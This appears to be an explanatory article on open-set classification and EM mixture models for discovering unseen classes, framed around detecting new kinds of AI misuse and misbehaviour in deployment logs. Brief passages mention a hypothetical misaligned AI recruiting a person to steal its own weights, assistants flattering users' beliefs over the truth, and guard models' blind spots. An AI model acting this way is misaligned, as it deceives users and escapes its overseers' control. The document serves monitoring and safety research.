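# Detecting unseen classes with mixture models, and whether the method can find new kinds of AI misuse

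## What is an unseen class, and why does an ordinary classifier miss it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of several classes, after training on examples that people have labelled. An ordinary classifier can only assign cases to the classes in its training data. Open-set classification is the harder task of sorting cases into those classes while flagging the ones that belong to none of them. One family of statistical methods adds an extra class to the model and fits that class to unlabelled data. These methods might help companies that run AI systems, because users keep finding new ways to do harm with those systems.

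Suppose a company trains a classifier to label conversations with its chatbot as fraud, malware or harmless. A few months later, some users start asking the chatbot to use the backgrounds of holiday photographs to work out where a former partner now lives. The company has no labelled examples of this, but the classifier can still only give each conversation one of its three labels. It would probably label many of them harmless, because they contain so much about streets and shop signs, and it might label one that involves a fake profile as fraud. In either case, it can assign the label a very high probability.

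Fraud, malware and harmless chat are known classes here, meaning the training data contains labelled examples of them. The stalking requests form an unseen class, which is absent from the training data but appears among the cases the classifier receives. Ordinary classifiers use closed-set classification. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, defines its assumption as a fixed list of classes with nothing outside it, so a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats the world as containing only cats and dogs. Open-set classification drops this assumption. In *Improved Robustness to Open Set Inputs via Tempered Mixup*, Roady, Hayes and Kanan (2020) number the known classes 1 to K and label a case K + 1, "unknown", when its acceptance score falls below a chosen threshold.

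Adding a fourth label, "other abuse", with its own training examples helps only with abuse that resembles those examples. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) distinguishes labelled catch-all examples like these from classes about which the training data contain no information. There is no limit to how many such unseen classes there may be.

### Why the probabilities leave no room for "none of these"

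To see where the high confidence comes from, it helps to write the classifier down as a calculation. Text first has to become numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an action, so that similar items lie close together; a conversation becomes a point $x$ in a space with perhaps several hundred dimensions. Each class $k$ has a density $f_k(x)$, which is high where conversations of that class lie thickly and low where they are rare. It also has a prior share $\pi_k$, its fraction of all cases before anyone looks at a particular one. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior probability, the probability that a case belongs to class $k$ given where it lies:

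$$P(Y=k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k f_k(x)}{\pi_1 f_1(x) + \pi_2 f_2(x) + \dots + \pi_K f_K(x)}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all K known classes, so the K posteriors always add up to one. Dividing by this sum removes the information about how badly the known classes as a group explain the case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless chats make up 98% of traffic, fraud 1.5% and malware 0.5%, and that a typical case has a density of about 0.001 under its own class. A stalking request has a density of $10^{-12}$ under harmless, $10^{-8}$ under fraud and $10^{-10}$ under malware. It fits all three classes badly. Even under fraud, the best of them, its density is a hundred thousand times lower than that of a typical fraud case. But multiplying each density by its class's share of traffic and dividing by the sum of the three products gives a posterior of 99% for fraud.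 This correctly identifies fraud as the best fit among the known classes, but it doesn't measure whether any of them fits well.

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the posteriors directly, without densities, but their usual final step, softmax, also makes the posteriors sum to one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLUs, common units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. It proves that, under a mild condition, moving almost any input ever further out in the same direction drives the probability of some class towards one. A confidence threshold cannot catch such inputs. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have limits, or to embeddings scaled to a fixed length,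 and overconfidence on these has to be measured case by case. The paper also shows that networks built from radial basis functions give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from their training data. This is better, but with three known classes, an input exactly midway between them would also get a probability of a third for each.

Some guard models, the classifiers that label an AI system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, don't require their scores to add up to 1. The one described in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) scores 14 harm categories independently, so a conversation can score high on several of them or low on all. The developers marked safe records as negative in all 14 categories during training, so a kind of abuse that resembles none of the 14 would tend to score low on all of them, as a safe conversation does.

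### Putting the missing term in

A mixture model describes data as drawn from several distributions (components), each with its own share. For a batch of unlabelled cases that contains one unseen class, the overall density is

$$p(x) = \pi_1 f_1(x) + \dots + \pi_K f_K(x) + \pi_{K+1} f_{K+1}(x)$$

where the shares, including the new one, add up to one. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a stalking request, and stalking requests have a density of 0.0001 at the point in question. Their term is then $10^{-7}$, against roughly $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ for the three known classes together. The posterior for fraud falls from 99% to under 0.2%, and nearly all the rest goes to the unseen class.

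This example assumed the share and density of the unseen class, which are unknown in practice. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them from the batch. It alternates between estimating the probability that each case came from each component, called the component's responsibility for the case, and refitting the components. The rejection class consists of the component or components fitted to cases that the known classes do not explain.

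### Ambiguous, unfamiliar, or a class of its own

People use "rejection" for different tasks. The oldest is declining to classify a case that sits between known classes, such as a fake invoice with a malicious attachment, which is about as likely to be fraud as malware. The theory goes back to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives Chow's rule as declining whenever the largest posterior falls below a threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and notes that more training data often won't remove the need for it, because the classes may really overlap. The rule would not reject the stalking request above, since 99% is above any sensible threshold.

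Novelty rejection, in the same survey, means declining to classify a case because it is very different from everything in the training data. Such a case may come from an unseen class, but Hendrickx and colleagues also list other origins, including broken sensors and inputs built to mislead the classifier. Harmless cases can also look unfamiliar. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili in its benchmark to measure such false alarms. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much a case differs from the training data, for instance by its distance from known examples.

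Conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one, separates the two kinds of rejection. With two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an input as ambiguous if its set contains both labels and as unfamiliar if the set is empty.

The term "open-set recognition" comes from computer vision. Face recognition researchers had already studied systems that encounter strangers as well as enrolled people, but Geng and colleagues credit the first formal statement of the general problem to Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, published in July 2013. That paper focused mainly on the support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form divides the space with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label. If it has learned to separate dogs from birds and frogs, it may well label a raccoon "dog", however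 far the raccoon lies from any dog in the training data. The classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, as Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) point out in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, so it can give a very odd case the wrong label with high confidence.

Scheirer and colleagues proposed measuring the problem as "open space risk", the fraction of the space a classifier assigns to a class that lies far from the known examples. A good open-set classifier keeps this fraction small while still fitting its training data. That limits how far from the known examples the classifier will apply a known label, but it gives no information about what lies beyond that limit.

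Estimating an unseen class from a batch of unlabelled cases is more ambitious. Mixture models and EM are meant for this task, which is the main subject from here on. In the setup of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, the analyst has labelled examples of the known classes, plus an unlabelled batch in which the class shares may have changed and a new class may have appeared. The setup assumes that the distribution of cases within each known class stays the same. The aim is to estimate the share of every class in the batch, including the new one, and to classify every case. Ecologists face a simple version with a single known class when they have confirmed sightings of a species and an unlabelled sample of sites where it may or may not live.

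The batch matters because one unusual conversation is hardly evidence of a class, but four hundred that lie close together might be. Even then, Liu and colleagues show that the data alone can't determine the unseen class's share of the batch or its density, because without further assumptions many combinations of the two fit the batch equally well.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Any of these methods ends in some cases being flagged and others not, and three ratios describe the result. Prevalence is the share of all cases that belong to a given class. Recall is the fraction of that class that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the fraction of everything else that it flags by mistake. Here are invented counts for 100,000 conversations:

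| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New kind of abuse | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Everything else | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

If 100 of 100,000 conversations (0.1%) are a new kind of abuse, a detector with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 1,059 conversations. Only 60 of those are the new abuse, about one in eighteen, and a human reviewer has to read the other seventeen. If the prevalence were 10%, 87% of the conversations flagged by the same detector would be the new abuse. New misuse is likely to be rare when it starts, so a false positive rate that would be acceptable for more common misuse can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

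Some papers use "positive" in the opposite sense, to mean a case accepted as known. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) uses a false positive rate that counts unknown cases wrongly accepted as known, which would be the 40 misses in the table above. It also counts misidentification, where the system correctly treats a case as known but puts it in the wrong known class. The recall and false positive rate of a detector for new abuse don't include that error.

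### New harms in the logs

The practical question is whether a fitted rejection class can find new harms in deployment logs, the records of an AI system's conversations and actions. Companies already find some by other means. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that detection tools, staff and outside partners point to suspicious activity, investigators work out what the person was doing, and the company uses the findings to improve its classifiers. This turns an unseen class into a known one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the cases the company considered most notable and novel, which span seven areas of harm, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A rejection class would be useful if it pointed investigators to such cases sooner.

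A missing class can be hard to notice even for people who are looking for one. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, and matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques. Every action fitted an existing category, though this is less surprising because they had selected accounts with enough detail to map. But the database had no entry for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous accounts, in which an AI agent chained together the stages of an attack without human intervention. The group behind one espionage campaign got the maximum risk score using 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used a similar number. A detector that examined one action at a time might have found nothing unfamiliar, because the new element was how the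 actions were combined.

New harms can also come from the model itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against that intent. Harms that the system causes without realising it are called mistakes. Someone reading logs will often struggle to tell misalignment from a mistake, and both count as misbehaviour by the model when looking for unanticipated failures. Misuse and misbehaviour can also overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

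OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports unwanted behaviour, during monitored internal use of a new model, that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. A detector may need different inputs for misuse and misbehaviour, because misuse often shows in what the user asks for, while misbehaviour can show only in the model's response. In three of the seven kinds of failure that Feng and colleagues test, the prompts come from the same distribution as the training data and only the responses are abnormal, as when the assistant supports a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. A mixture model fitted only to embeddings of users' messages could not find these failures, even if its assumptions held.

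## How does EM fit a class for cases that match nothing known?

People usually label only a small part of a large dataset, and the places where labels are missing can be a clue to an unseen class. In *A mixture model and EM-based algorithm for class discovery*, Miller and Browning (2003) built a mixture model that uses this clue. It treats the presence or absence of a label as data, like the case's other features, and allows for classes that nobody has discovered yet. Earlier methods for learning from labelled and unlabelled cases together assumed that every unlabelled case came from a known class.

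The model has two types of component. "Predefined" components generate cases from the known classes, and a random subset of these cases is labelled. "Nonpredefined" components generate only unlabelled cases, which may be a new class or scattered outliers. The analyst doesn't have to specify each component's type in advance, because an extended form of EM estimates it along with the component's share of the cases and its density.

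Suppose reviewers have labelled a random tenth of the cases in each known class. The probability that 50 cases from a known class all lack labels is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so a tight cluster of 50 unlabelled cases is probably something new. For a cluster of ten, the probability is 35%, so the missing labels are very weak evidence of a new class. The reasoning also depends on the labels being missing at random. If the reviewers neglected one kind of case within a known class, those cases would look like a new class too.

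Miller and Browning tested the model on three tasks: training more robust classifiers, classifying with the option to reject, and picking out the unlabelled cases that came from unknown classes. Their experiments, which included discovering topics in Reuters news, showed that knowing which cases had labels helped EM learn accurate mixtures. They described the third task as only a step towards discovering classes. A component without labels is a candidate for a new class, and an expert still has to look at its cases and decide what they have in common.

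### The likelihood and the two steps

Bouveyron (2014), in *Adaptive Mixture Discriminant Analysis for Supervised Learning with Unobserved Classes*, used this idea to extend a standard classifier. Adaptive mixture discriminant analysis (AMDA) describes each class by a Gaussian, a bell curve in any number of dimensions. The Gaussian's mean $\mu$ is its centre, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives its width in each direction and its tilt. The model has $K$ Gaussians for the known classes and $H$ more for new ones. Bouveyron tested it on artificial and real datasets, and also used it to look for unobserved communities in a social network.

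In the simpler version of AMDA, the labelled data fix the means and covariances of the known classes. EM then has to find the new Gaussians, and the shares of all classes, in a batch of $N$ unlabelled cases. It looks for the values that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log densities of all the cases in the batch:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left\{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\phi(x_i;\bar\mu_k,\bar\Sigma_k) + \sum_{h=K+1}^{K+H}\pi_h\,\phi(x_i;\mu_h,\Sigma_h)\right\}$$

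Here $\phi$ is the Gaussian density, and a bar marks a value that stays fixed. If the cases had labels, the best mean for a new class would be the average of its members. The cases have no labels, so no formula gives the answer directly, and EM works towards it by repeating two steps, the E-step and the M-step.

The E-step computes the responsibility of each component $c$ for each case $i$, using the current shares, means and covariances. This is Bayes' rule with the new classes in the denominator:

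$$t_{ic} = \frac{\pi_c\,\phi(x_i;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+H}\pi_j\,\phi(x_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}$$

The M-step treats these responsibilities as fractional memberships. A case with a responsibility of 0.3 counts as three tenths of a member. The effective size of new class $h$ is $N_h = \sum_i t_{ih}$, and the updates are

$$\pi_h = \frac{N_h}{N},\qquad \mu_h = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_i t_{ih}\,x_i,\qquad \Sigma_h = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_i t_{ih}\,(x_i-\mu_h)(x_i-\mu_h)^{\top}$$

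The new mean is a weighted average of all the cases in the batch, and the new covariance is their weighted spread around it. The E-step then runs again with the updated values. A full round never lowers the likelihood, and the algorithm stops when the likelihood is barely rising.

### One round by hand

In this example, each case has a single measurement $x$. The two known classes are normal distributions with means 0 and 6 and variance 1, written N(0,1) and N(6,1), and each has a share of 0.45. The new component starts as N(3,1) with a share of 0.10.

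At $x=3$, the new component's share times its density is 0.10 × 0.399, or 0.0399. Each of the two known classes contributes 0.45 × 0.00443, or 0.0020. The new component's responsibility is 0.0399 divided by the total of 0.0439, which is 0.91. At $x=1$, the new component contributes 0.0054 and the class centred on 0 contributes 0.1089, so the new component's responsibility is only 0.05. Because its share is small, the new component gets a high responsibility only where the known classes fit a case poorly.

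Now suppose that the batch has ten cases, at −1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The E-step gives these responsibilities:

| Position of the case | Cases | New component's responsibility for each |
|---|---:|---:|
| −1 or 7 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| 0 or 6 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 1 or 5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

The responsibilities add up to 1.51, so the M-step raises the new component's share from 0.10 to 0.15. The responsibilities times the positions add up to 5.03, and dividing by 1.51 moves the mean from 3 to 3.33. The case at 4 accounts for most of this shift. The variance falls from 1 to 0.53 because two cases that lie close together now have nearly all the weight. After many more rounds, the component settles at a mean of about 3.46, a share of just under 0.18 and a variance of about 0.25.

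The known classes' shares also need updating. *Unobserved classes and extra variables in high-dimensional discriminant analysis* (Fop, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) re-estimates every share from the batch, which here gives 0.40 for the class at 0 and 0.45 for the class at 6. Bouveyron instead keeps the known classes in their training proportions and scales them down to make room for the new class, which gives each of them 0.42. This assumes that the new class reduced every known class's share by the same fraction. Re-estimating is better if fraud might have doubled since training, as in open-set label shift.

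### Refit everything, or freeze the known classes?

The inductive version described so far learns the known classes from labelled data, freezes them, and then searches for new classes in the batch. The labelled data are not needed after the first phase, which Fop and colleagues consider an advantage when new data arrive in streams.

Bouveyron's transductive version refits the known classes along with the new ones, using both labelled and unlabelled cases. Its log-likelihood has one term for the labelled cases, whose classes are certain, and another for the unlabelled ones. In the M-step, a labelled case counts fully towards its own class, and an unlabelled case counts towards each class in proportion to that class's responsibility for it. When there are few labels, the unlabelled cases can improve a poor estimate of a known class. But those from a new class can also shift the estimate of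 a known class towards them, which can't happen when the known classes are frozen.

Pooling labelled and unlabelled cases can also understate a new class's share of the batch. In the M-step given in *Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning* (Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy, 2020), the transductive share of a class is its fraction of the labelled and unlabelled cases combined. If there are 2,000 labelled cases and a batch of 1,000 unlabelled cases, 100 of which belong to a new class, that class's share is 3.3%, although it makes up 10% of the batch. The smaller share lowers the class's responsibilities in the next E-step.

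Freezing can make cases from a known class look new. If the class has changed since training, or was never Gaussian, its frozen component fits some of its cases poorly, and EM can fit a new component to them. Liu and colleagues' estimator also uses EM but doesn't assume that the classes are Gaussian.

### How many new classes?

EM needs to know $H$, the number of new components, before it starts. More components can always fit the batch at least as well, so the likelihood alone would favour adding them without end. An information criterion subtracts a penalty for every extra parameter. AMDA can use several of these. The worked example in Bouveyron's *amdat*, the documentation of an R function for the transductive version, hides one of the three species in the well-known Iris flower data, fits models with two to five classes and keeps the one with the best Akaike information criterion. Fop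 and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in the form

$$\mathrm{BIC}_H = 2L - \eta_H\log N$$

where $\eta_H$ is the number of parameters that EM estimates from the batch. They fit the model for several values of $H$ and keep the one with the highest BIC. If $H=0$ wins, the method has found no new class.

In the ten-case example, $2L$ is 5.6 higher with the new component than with the best fit of the two known classes alone. The component adds three parameters (a share, a mean and a variance), so the BIC penalty is 3 × log 10, or 6.9. This exceeds the gain, so BIC rejects a new class for the two odd cases. If the batch contained every case ten times, the gain would be 56 and the penalty only 13.8, so BIC would accept a new class with the same share, mean and variance.

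The penalty grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In $R$ dimensions, a Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix adds one share, $R$ means and $R(R+1)/2$ variances and covariances, which comes to 45,451 parameters for an embedding of 300 numbers. In a batch of 100,000 conversations, the penalty is about 523,000, so a new class with 100 members would be accepted only if each member raised the log-likelihood by about 2,600 on average. A hundred cases are also far too few to estimate such a matrix. A class restricted to the same width in every direction needs only 302 parameters and a much more plausible gain of about 17 per member. But a long, thin cluster may then need several round components, and so look like several classes.

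### Missing galaxies

Bazell and Miller, in *Class Discovery in Galaxy Classification*, tested this approach on 5,217 galaxies in five classes from one astronomical catalogue, and on 54,007 objects in seven classes from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They removed every label from one or two classes and kept about 10% of the labels from the others. Their model was a variant from a companion paper, Miller and Browning's *A mixture model framework for class discovery and outlier detection* (2003). It first fits all the components, each with its own probability of producing an unlabelled case. It then treats a component as nonpredefined if that probability is closer to 1 than to the average across components.

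The main test was whether the model correctly classified each unlabelled object as belonging to a known or a missing class. With the number of components chosen by BIC, the mixture was wrong for 4.2% of the Sloan objects on average. A neural network that flagged objects when its output did not clearly favour one known class was wrong for 11.7%. Much of this gap comes from one of the 13 set-ups, in which the network was wrong for 87% of the objects. Without that set-up, the averages are 3.6% and 5.4%. On the smaller catalogue, both methods were wrong for just over 27% of the objects. The comparison favours the network, because Bazell and Miller tuned its threshold with the true labels, which would not be available in practice.

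These error rates don't show how poorly the method did on rare classes. High-redshift quasars made up 0.44% of the Sloan data. When they were the missing class, the mixture had no nonpredefined component and missed all of them, but its error rate was only 0.49% because nearly all the other objects belonged to known classes. Bazell and Miller fitted models with up to 80 components and expected that finding classes this rare would take more than 100. The stalking requests in the earlier example were even rarer, at 0.1% of conversations.

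When new components did appear, they often mixed objects of different kinds. On the smaller catalogue, BIC selected about nine new components on average, although only one or two classes were missing. Bazell and Miller matched each new component to the missing class most common in it, and 79% of the objects didn't belong to the matched class. On the Sloan data, the figure was 39%.

### Starting values and false summits

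The fit EM reaches can depend on where it starts. Because a round never lowers the likelihood, EM can't pass through a worse fit to reach a better one, and it may stop at a local maximum. For example, a new component that starts inside a known class might take over part of that class instead of fitting a new one. The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

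Bazell and Miller did this and still suspected that many of their fits were poor. Larger missing classes generally needed more components, but when two classes making up 55% of the smaller catalogue were missing, their best model had only 13. They concluded that this run had probably found an unusually good solution, and that runs with other numbers of components had got stuck at worse ones.

Fop and colleagues choose starting points by grouping the batch with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges similar cases and groups. They match one cluster to each known class by comparing means and covariances, then start the new classes from the leftover clusters. Cappozzo and colleagues instead start each new class from randomly drawn cases, one more than the number of dimensions. With six dimensions, they would draw seven cases, and if a class makes up 0.1% of the batch, the draw would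 contain none of its members 99.3% of the time. EM can still move towards the class from elsewhere, but it would take many random starts to be reasonably sure that one begins near it.

The highest peak in the likelihood may also be meaningless. If a Gaussian is centred exactly on one case, shrinking its variance towards zero raises its density there without limit, and the likelihood goes to infinity. More often, the component shrinks around a few cases that happen to lie almost on a line. This problem arises when EM is used to find new classes in unlabelled data, but not in ordinary supervised training, where the labels settle which cases belong to which class.

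Cappozzo and colleagues drew 300 labelled and 300 unlabelled cases from the same three well-separated Gaussians, so there was no new class to find. They then fitted models with a cap on the ratio between the largest and smallest variances, measured along the axes of all the Gaussians. With a cap so high that it had almost no effect, the best-scoring model contained a fourth class of two cases. Its log-likelihood was −2187, better than the −2257 of the model with a sensible cap. When there is no better information, they suggest setting the cap from the known classes. This rules out classes of two cases, but it can also distort a real new class that is much tighter than any known one, such as many near-identical messages from one script.

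### When the new data have more measurements

A new batch sometimes includes measurements that the training data lacked. For instance, a company whose labelled examples contain only text might start recording which tools its AI agent uses. Ignoring the extra measurements could discard the information that sets a new class apart.

Fop and colleagues extend the inductive version of AMDA to this case. They keep each known class's means and covariances fixed for the old measurements. EM then estimates how the new measurements depend on the old ones within each known class, and the method combines this with the fixed values to get a single Gaussian over all the measurements. It works this way because filling in the missing covariances directly could produce an invalid matrix. The new classes have no fixed values, so EM estimates them in the ordinary way.

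Fop and colleagues' first test used simulated data for three types of Italian wine, with 27 chemical measurements per wine and one type missing from the training data. An ordinary classifier did worst. AMDA could find the extra class but could only use the measurements in the training data. The extended method used all 27, and even when the training data had only three of them, it performed about as well as a classifier trained on all the wines and measurements. However, the data were simulated from Gaussian distributions, so the model's main assumption was exactly true.

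The honey test used 1,090 real infrared spectra of Irish honey, 290 from pure samples and the rest from samples adulterated with one of five sugar syrups. Fop and colleagues trained the model on two thirds of the samples, at half the resolution and with one syrup left out. The method found the right number of new classes in only 34 of 100 random splits. A version that also selected the most informative wavelengths did so in 79.

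In those 79 runs, the second version's classification errors were comparable to those of a classifier trained on every syrup. But Fop and colleagues report classification error only for the successful runs, which leaves out the 21 failures. The task was also fairly easy. The missing syrup was always beet sucrose or dextrose, whose spectra differ clearly from the others, and it made up about 11% of the test samples. The other syrups overlap heavily with pure honey. The increase from 34 to 79 successful runs still suggests that irrelevant measurements make the method fail much more often. This matters for embeddings, since most of their dimensions may have nothing to do with a particular kind of misuse.

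### A new class or just odd cases?

The new component described so far is compact, meaning that its cases lie close together and presumably share something. A batch may also contain odd cases that have nothing in common with each other, such as corrupted text or a conversation in an invented language. In Miller and Browning's model, a nonpredefined component can represent either a compact group or these scattered outliers. An investigator needs to distinguish them because a compact group suggests a pattern, while scattered outliers have to be read one by one.

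A narrow component doesn't capture outliers far from its center. In the worked example, the new component, N(3,1), has an even lower density at $x=15$ than the known class, N(6,1), so the E-step assigns a case there to the known class with near certainty. Widening the new component's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises its responsibility at 15 to almost 1. But a wide component spreads its density thinly, so its responsibility at $x=3$, in the middle of the supposed new class, falls from 0.91 to 0.50. A model that has to find both outliers and new classes therefore needs a wide component for the outliers and a narrow one for each new class, or some other way of setting the outliers aside.

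Cappozzo and colleagues use trimming to set aside cases that match nothing known. Before each E-step, the algorithm discards a fixed fraction of the cases, those with the lowest density under the current model. It does this separately for the labelled and unlabelled data, and a discarded case can return in a later round if its density rises enough. For labelled cases, the algorithm uses only the density under the class on the label. A fraud case labelled "malware" has a low density under the malware class, so trimming removes mislabelled cases as well as outliers. The method makes no assumption about how the outliers are distributed, and Cappozzo and colleagues prove that, even with trimming, no round lowers the likelihood of the cases it keeps.

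They compared this trimming method with AMDA on simulated data in six dimensions, with two known classes and one new class. In the hardest unequal mix, the unlabelled batch contained 60 cases of the new class and 120 outliers. AMDA had very high recall for the new class (the fraction it assigned to an unseen class), except when the known classes had complicated shapes or overlapped. But it tended to merge the outliers and the new class into one large extra component, whose estimated mean and covariance were badly wrong. The trimming method had slightly lower recall but kept the two apart, provided that it ran from many starting points. A method can therefore have high recall for an unseen class just because it puts everything unusual into one class.

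The analyst has to choose the trimming fraction in advance, and if it is larger than a rare class, the algorithm can discard the whole class. Suppose the algorithm discards 5% of the batch and a new kind of misuse makes up 0.1% of it. Until a component fits the new cases, they have some of the lowest densities in the batch, so the algorithm is likely to remove them as outliers unless one of the starting points happens to lie nearby.

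## When can the share of an unseen class be recovered at all?

EM always returns some share for a new class, but a very different share might fit the batch exactly as well. In that case, neither more data nor more starting points would show which is right. A share is identifiable only if no other value is compatible with the distribution of the data.

One known class is enough to show the problem. Suppose it is harmless chat, the unseen class is the stalking requests, and the company records only how many photographs the user attached to each conversation. In the training data, 50% of harmless chats have no photograph, 30% have one and 20% have two. With invented numbers, here are two ways to split a batch of 1,000 conversations:

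| | No photograph | One | Two | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole batch | 300 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Split A: harmless | 300 | 180 | 120 | 600 |
| Split A: unseen | 0 | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Split B: harmless | 150 | 90 | 60 | 300 |
| Split B: unseen | 150 | 210 | 340 | 700 |

Both splits add up to the batch, and harmless chats keep their 50:30:20 pattern in both. Split B differs only in assigning half of split A's harmless chats to the unseen class.

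The same thing can happen with any number of known classes. Liu and colleagues multiply every known share by some number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and let the unseen class absorb the rest:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k f_k(x)+\pi_{K+1}f_{K+1}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho\,\pi_k f_k(x)+\pi^*_{K+1}f^*_{K+1}(x)$$

$$\pi^*_{K+1}=1-\rho(1-\pi_{K+1}),\qquad f^*_{K+1}(x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k f_k(x)+\pi_{K+1}f_{K+1}(x)}{\pi^*_{K+1}}$$

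With $\rho=0.5$, an unseen share of 40% becomes 70%. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that even unlimited data could not rule out that every case in the batch is new.

The choice of split also affects individual cases. A conversation without photographs is certainly harmless under split A, but has only a 50% chance of being harmless under split B. The order of suspicion stays the same. Blanchard and colleagues show that, with one known class, the best way to rank cases is by the batch's density divided by the known class's density, whatever the unseen share is. The ratios here are 0.6, 1 and 2, so reviewers could start with the two-photograph conversations without knowing how many of them are harmless.

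When only one class is known, researchers call the problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning. The "positive" class is the known one, which here is harmless chat. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey (Bekker and Davis, 2018), gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have, so a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may or may not have the disease. Much of the theory for several known classes builds on this simpler case.

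### Known shares and classes that don't overlap

If the analyst knows each class's share of the batch, they can recover the unseen class by subtracting the known classes. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that the unseen class's share times its density equals the batch's density minus the known classes' part. If 60% of the batch is harmless, subtracting 300, 180 and 120 harmless conversations from the three columns leaves split A's unseen class.

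A harmless share of 80% is impossible because it would require 400 conversations without photographs, and the batch has only 300. But any share up to 60% gives a valid split, so an analyst who assumes too low a share gets no warning. Liu and colleagues found in simulations that assuming the wrong share can make classification much worse. Reviewers could estimate the share by reading a random sample, but if the new abuse makes up 0.1% of traffic, a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about one example.

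Another option is to assume that the unseen class never occurs where the known classes do. Its share is then the fraction of the batch that falls where the known classes never occur. If harmless chats never include audio and the new abuse always does, a batch in which 40% of chats include audio has an unseen share of 40%. This assumption is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. In split A, the classes overlap because both include conversations with one and two photographs, and a weaker assumption still recovers the share.

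### A region free of the unseen class

Suppose stalking requests always come with a photograph, while half of all harmless conversations have none. If 300 conversations in a batch have no photograph, all 300 are harmless, so the batch contains 600 harmless conversations in total.

The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which column is free of the unseen class. In each column where harmless chats occur, the batch's density divided by the known class's density equals the known share if there are no unseen cases, and is higher if there are. If at least one of these columns has no unseen cases, the smallest ratio is the known share, which is 0.6 here.

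With several known classes, the analyst must also be able to tell them apart in the free region, where the unseen class never occurs. This requires that no known class's density there is a weighted sum of the others'. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, call the existence of such a region weak positivity. They prove that it is necessary when there are finitely many possible inputs, every class is present in the batch and nothing restricts the form of the unseen class. This is because, if some unseen cases occur everywhere the known classes do, one can relabel a few of them as known and get another valid split.

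Weak positivity isn't sufficient, because different splits can have different free regions. Garg and colleagues show this with two known classes and five possible inputs. Scaled up to a batch of 1,000 cases, their example looks like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known class 1, distribution | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Known class 2, distribution | 56% | 30% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
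| Whole batch, cases | 356 | 207 | 90 | 42 | 305 |
| Unseen cases if the known shares are 30% and 30% | 68 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 305 |
| Unseen cases if the known shares are 19% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 305 |

Both solutions satisfy weak positivity. The unseen class has a 40% share in the first, where it never produces input 3 or 4, and a 31% share in the second, where it never produces input 1 or 2.

Garg and colleagues prove that either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. One, strong positivity, requires every known class to have some input where only that class occurs. Suppose half of fraud cases mention a bank transfer and 40% of malware cases contain a script, and no other cases do either. If 15% of the batch mentions a transfer and 12% contains a script, fraud and malware each make up 30% of the batch, and the unseen class is the remaining 40%. The three classes can overlap in every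 other respect. Their estimator, PULSE, relies on this condition.

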